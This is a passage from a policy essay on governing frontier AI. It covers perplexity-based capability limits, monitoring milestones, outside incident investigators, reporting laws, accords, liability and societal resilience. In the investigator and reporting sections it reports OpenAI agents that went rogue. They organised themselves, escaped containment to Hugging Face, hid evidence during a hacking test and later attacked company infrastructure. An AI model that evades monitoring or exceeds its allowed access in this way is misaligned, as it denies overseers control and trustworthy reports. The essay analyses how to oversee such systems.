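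He wants developers to commit to staying within a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone, he suggests, would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He has not said where the first limit should be or who would verify it. AInauten's *An Alien Mind*, which summarises an earlier essay of his, reports that he wanted outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce such commitments.

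A waiting period and a capability limit put the burden of proof on different people. After 60 days, work resumes unless an agency finds a reason to extend the wait, whereas under Pachocki's limit, work stays stopped until somebody shows that monitoring has improved. Amodei's safety thresholds would work more like Pachocki's limit. The waiting period alone is a fairly weak restriction, because it would allow about six generations of self-improving models a year at 60 days, or four at 90, with no limit on how much each generation improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast".

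### Whether a fixed limit would hold

Suppose developers agree in January not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, and one of them then trains models that score 0.74, 0.72 and 0.69. Reviewers who use a moving baseline may well approve all three. The model at 0.69 still breaches the agreement, however ordinary it looks, so the limit can work without anyone feeling alarmed.

A written limit can still be waived repeatedly, as NASA's launch constraint was. A limit is harder to weaken if the people it restrains cannot lift it alone and if they have stated in advance what evidence would justify lifting it.

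Developers could still revise a shared limit together, and they would all have a commercial reason to do so. Such revisions can come late. Anthropic narrowed its rule on theft by insiders eight days before first having to apply it. Pachocki's milestone also leaves room for interpretation, since a company with a new monitor that catches most bad behaviour could announce that it is the awaited successor. It would be better to agree on a test now, such as requiring the monitor to catch 99 of 100 sabotage attempts planted by outsiders. If the evidence later shows that the limit was too strict, developers should loosen it, as biologists loosened their guidelines after Asilomar.

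A more serious objection is that perplexity measures the wrong thing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki concedes that his measure misses such advances, which is presumably why he wants other measurements too.

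Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's score only because Microsoft split text the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a further caveat from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. This seems less damaging, since a limit on dangerous ability doesn't need to track factual accuracy. The bigger worry is that a company near the limit would find ways to add ability that the score doesn't measure.

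Critics also think limits would protect the companies proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating developers who can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulators.

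In June, Anthropic had partly answered the point about small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. A common ceiling also holds back the leading developers most, because they reach it first and others can then catch up.

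The criticism has more force when it concerns who drafts the rules. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would override some state laws and stop the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Officials would have to prove that a kind of harm nobody has seen before was imminent, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", although it later postponed training its next model.

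### Investigators who need no invitation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and the airline has no say in that choice. The board has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. It neither writes nor enforces the safety rules, so it can blame the regulator as freely as the airline. It can demand records and question witnesses. It lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical knowledge, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out and writes the conclusions itself. Courts cannot admit its report as evidence in a suit for damages, so witnesses have one less reason to be guarded.

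The US National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that stops trains automatically. Congress did not require it until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. The board had not got used to the danger in those four decades, but its persistence alone was not enough to bring about the change.

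After the July 2026 incident, METR asked for access similar to an accident investigator's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the misbehaviour went away. This work could take weeks or months.

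OpenAI gave the investigators six days in its offices. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that they could study the logs only there and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part, says that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts and that the investigators took no payment. They used AI models to help read this material, and METR's chief scientist found those models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for their evidence and on models similar to the rogue agents for much of the reading.

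The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was the most detailed account of what the agents did, but it could not explain the staff's behaviour in the same detail. According to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training or their later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. An NTSB investigator would have started by asking the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June. The investigators also wrote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to be polite about it, although these investigators still published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI.

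Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's conditions for independence exclude evaluators who own a stake in the company or depend on it financially.

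This may be more useful for detecting normalised risk than an investigation after an accident, because people who are there every week can see how staff treat alerts that come to nothing. Anthropic gives its other evaluators much less access, and one of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs approval to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but thinks it has not fully held up in practice.

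Anthropic still picks its evaluators and admits them voluntarily, whereas an airline cannot refuse the NTSB. Unlike NTSB investigators, METR's staff also now work beside the people they assess, as the bank examiners did. Replacing some of these evaluators each year would bring in people who have not got used to the company, but it would also remove others just as they have learned how it works.

### Duties in law and promises outside it

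Some governments already require companies to report incidents, and the American government has several arrangements that rest mainly on consent.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protection for safety staff who speak up | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; employees can sue over retaliation |
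| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay; protection for whistleblowers | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US testing framework | Government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | A June 2026 executive order called for it; officials were withholding details in early November | None in the order itself, though officials have used export controls |
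| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee | Six companies signed it on 29 September | None |
| Bills in Congress | Independent oversight and shutdown powers in some, a ban on superintelligence in another | Pending | None unless Congress passes them |

The Californian and European duties mostly begin after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, an incident is critical if the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. Nobody was hurt in the July incident, so it doesn't meet those definitions. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's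 agents hid evidence during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue for or against applying this definition.

The European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice agree to report these incidents within deadlines that range from two days, for disrupted infrastructure, to fifteen days. The rules apply to models on the European market, so their effect on an unreleased prototype is uncertain.

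A near miss can therefore go unreported in both places, though regulators would need to count near misses to see a risk growing. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, wants to require companies to report containment failures too. Such a requirement would have covered OpenAI's agents in May, weeks before they reached Hugging Face. Without a precise definition, developers would either report thousands of trivial events or decide for themselves which ones counted.

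SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to state or federal authorities or to someone at the company who can deal with the problem. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law helps less with gradual drift than with a definite warning, because drift rarely produces one specific danger to report. It also may not cover an engineer outside the safety team who happens to see the alert. The European Commission has had a channel for anonymous reports about AI since November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

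The American testing framework is officially voluntary. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an analysis reported in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), this amounts to licensing in practice. Officials' power to hold back a model is a real check, but unless they publish the standard they apply, outsiders cannot tell whether they approve later models on the same terms as earlier ones.

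The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

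Outside auditors give the accord more substance than a promise to be careful, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, it could relax them and an auditor could still truthfully report that they work as intended.

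Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would provide for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the president has opposed broad restrictions.

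Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that approving models case by case can work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their concern is a good reason for an agency to refuse approval when the evidence is unclear, but a weaker reason to have no agency, since the companies face the same uncertainty and also want to sell the model.

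### Charging for harm in advance

Unlike these rules, liability leaves a company free to choose its precautions and makes it pay for the damage if they fail. Amodei wants existing liability to stay in place alongside new regulation, so that a company that follows the rules but fails to take reasonable care still has to pay.

Courts usually look at common practice when they decide what care is reasonable, which is a problem if a whole industry has got used to a risk. But they don't have to accept that practice. In 1928, two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast could have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court held the owners of these two liable because an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

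The threat of paying damages deters a company much less when the harm would exceed what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and could halve the risk by spending $2 billion on testing. The testing would avert $5 billion of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But because the company can pay at most $200 billion, the testing would save it only $1 billion in expected damages, so it is financially better off skipping the tests. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing because there would be no claimants.

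Compulsory insurance could correct part of this. An insurer that had to cover the whole trillion would need at least $10 billion a year in premiums, or $5 billion less if the company ran the tests. The company would then have a reason to spend the $2 billion years before any disaster. Such an insurer would be hard to find because the world's reinsurers together hold less than $1 trillion in capital. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators buy cover and share the cost of a large accident, up to about $16 billion. Congress decides what happens above that.

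Insurers can also get used to a danger. Before September 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism at no extra charge, even though a bomb had exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993. After the 2001 attacks many insurers excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a program to share insurers' losses from it. There have been no claims for AI catastrophes, so an insurer that based its price on past claims would probably charge too little, as insurers did for terrorism. Competitors would undercut an insurer that charged more.

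In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make companies pay for the risk of such a disaster before it happens. They would award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company was risking a much larger, uninsurable one. If agents did $5 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster, punitive damages would add $100 million, charged while the company still exists to pay.

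The court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is as hard for a judge as for a safety team. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be twenty times. A company facing damages this large would have a strong reason not to look for near misses or report them. Such damages would therefore have to come with mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

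### Preparing for the harm itself

All of these measures are meant to change what developers do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), focus more on the rest of society. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

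Resilience mainly reduces L, the size of the loss, in the rule for when a precaution is worthwhile. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers loses less to a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an escaped agent. It is protected even if every developer has stopped worrying, and it can buy backup equipment without first settling how likely an attack is. Anthropic's June framework also calls for investment in withstanding cyberattacks and biological attacks, so resilience has support from people who expect much worse from AI than Kapoor and his colleagues do.

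Resilience can conflict with shared limits. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves defenders with fewer tools. Supporters of limits would answer that wide access also gives attackers more tools. Which effect is larger probably depends on the hazard. For example, software companies can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but vaccinating a population takes months.

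A society also cannot prepare to recover from its own extinction, so the case for resilience is strongest for harms that leave most people alive and able to respond. People can practise for those harms. A hospital, for example, can disconnect its network for an afternoon to find out which wards cannot cope before an attack happens. However, a developer might take more risks with its next model if it knows its customers are well prepared, so a regulator would have reason to exclude drill results from the developer's case for release.
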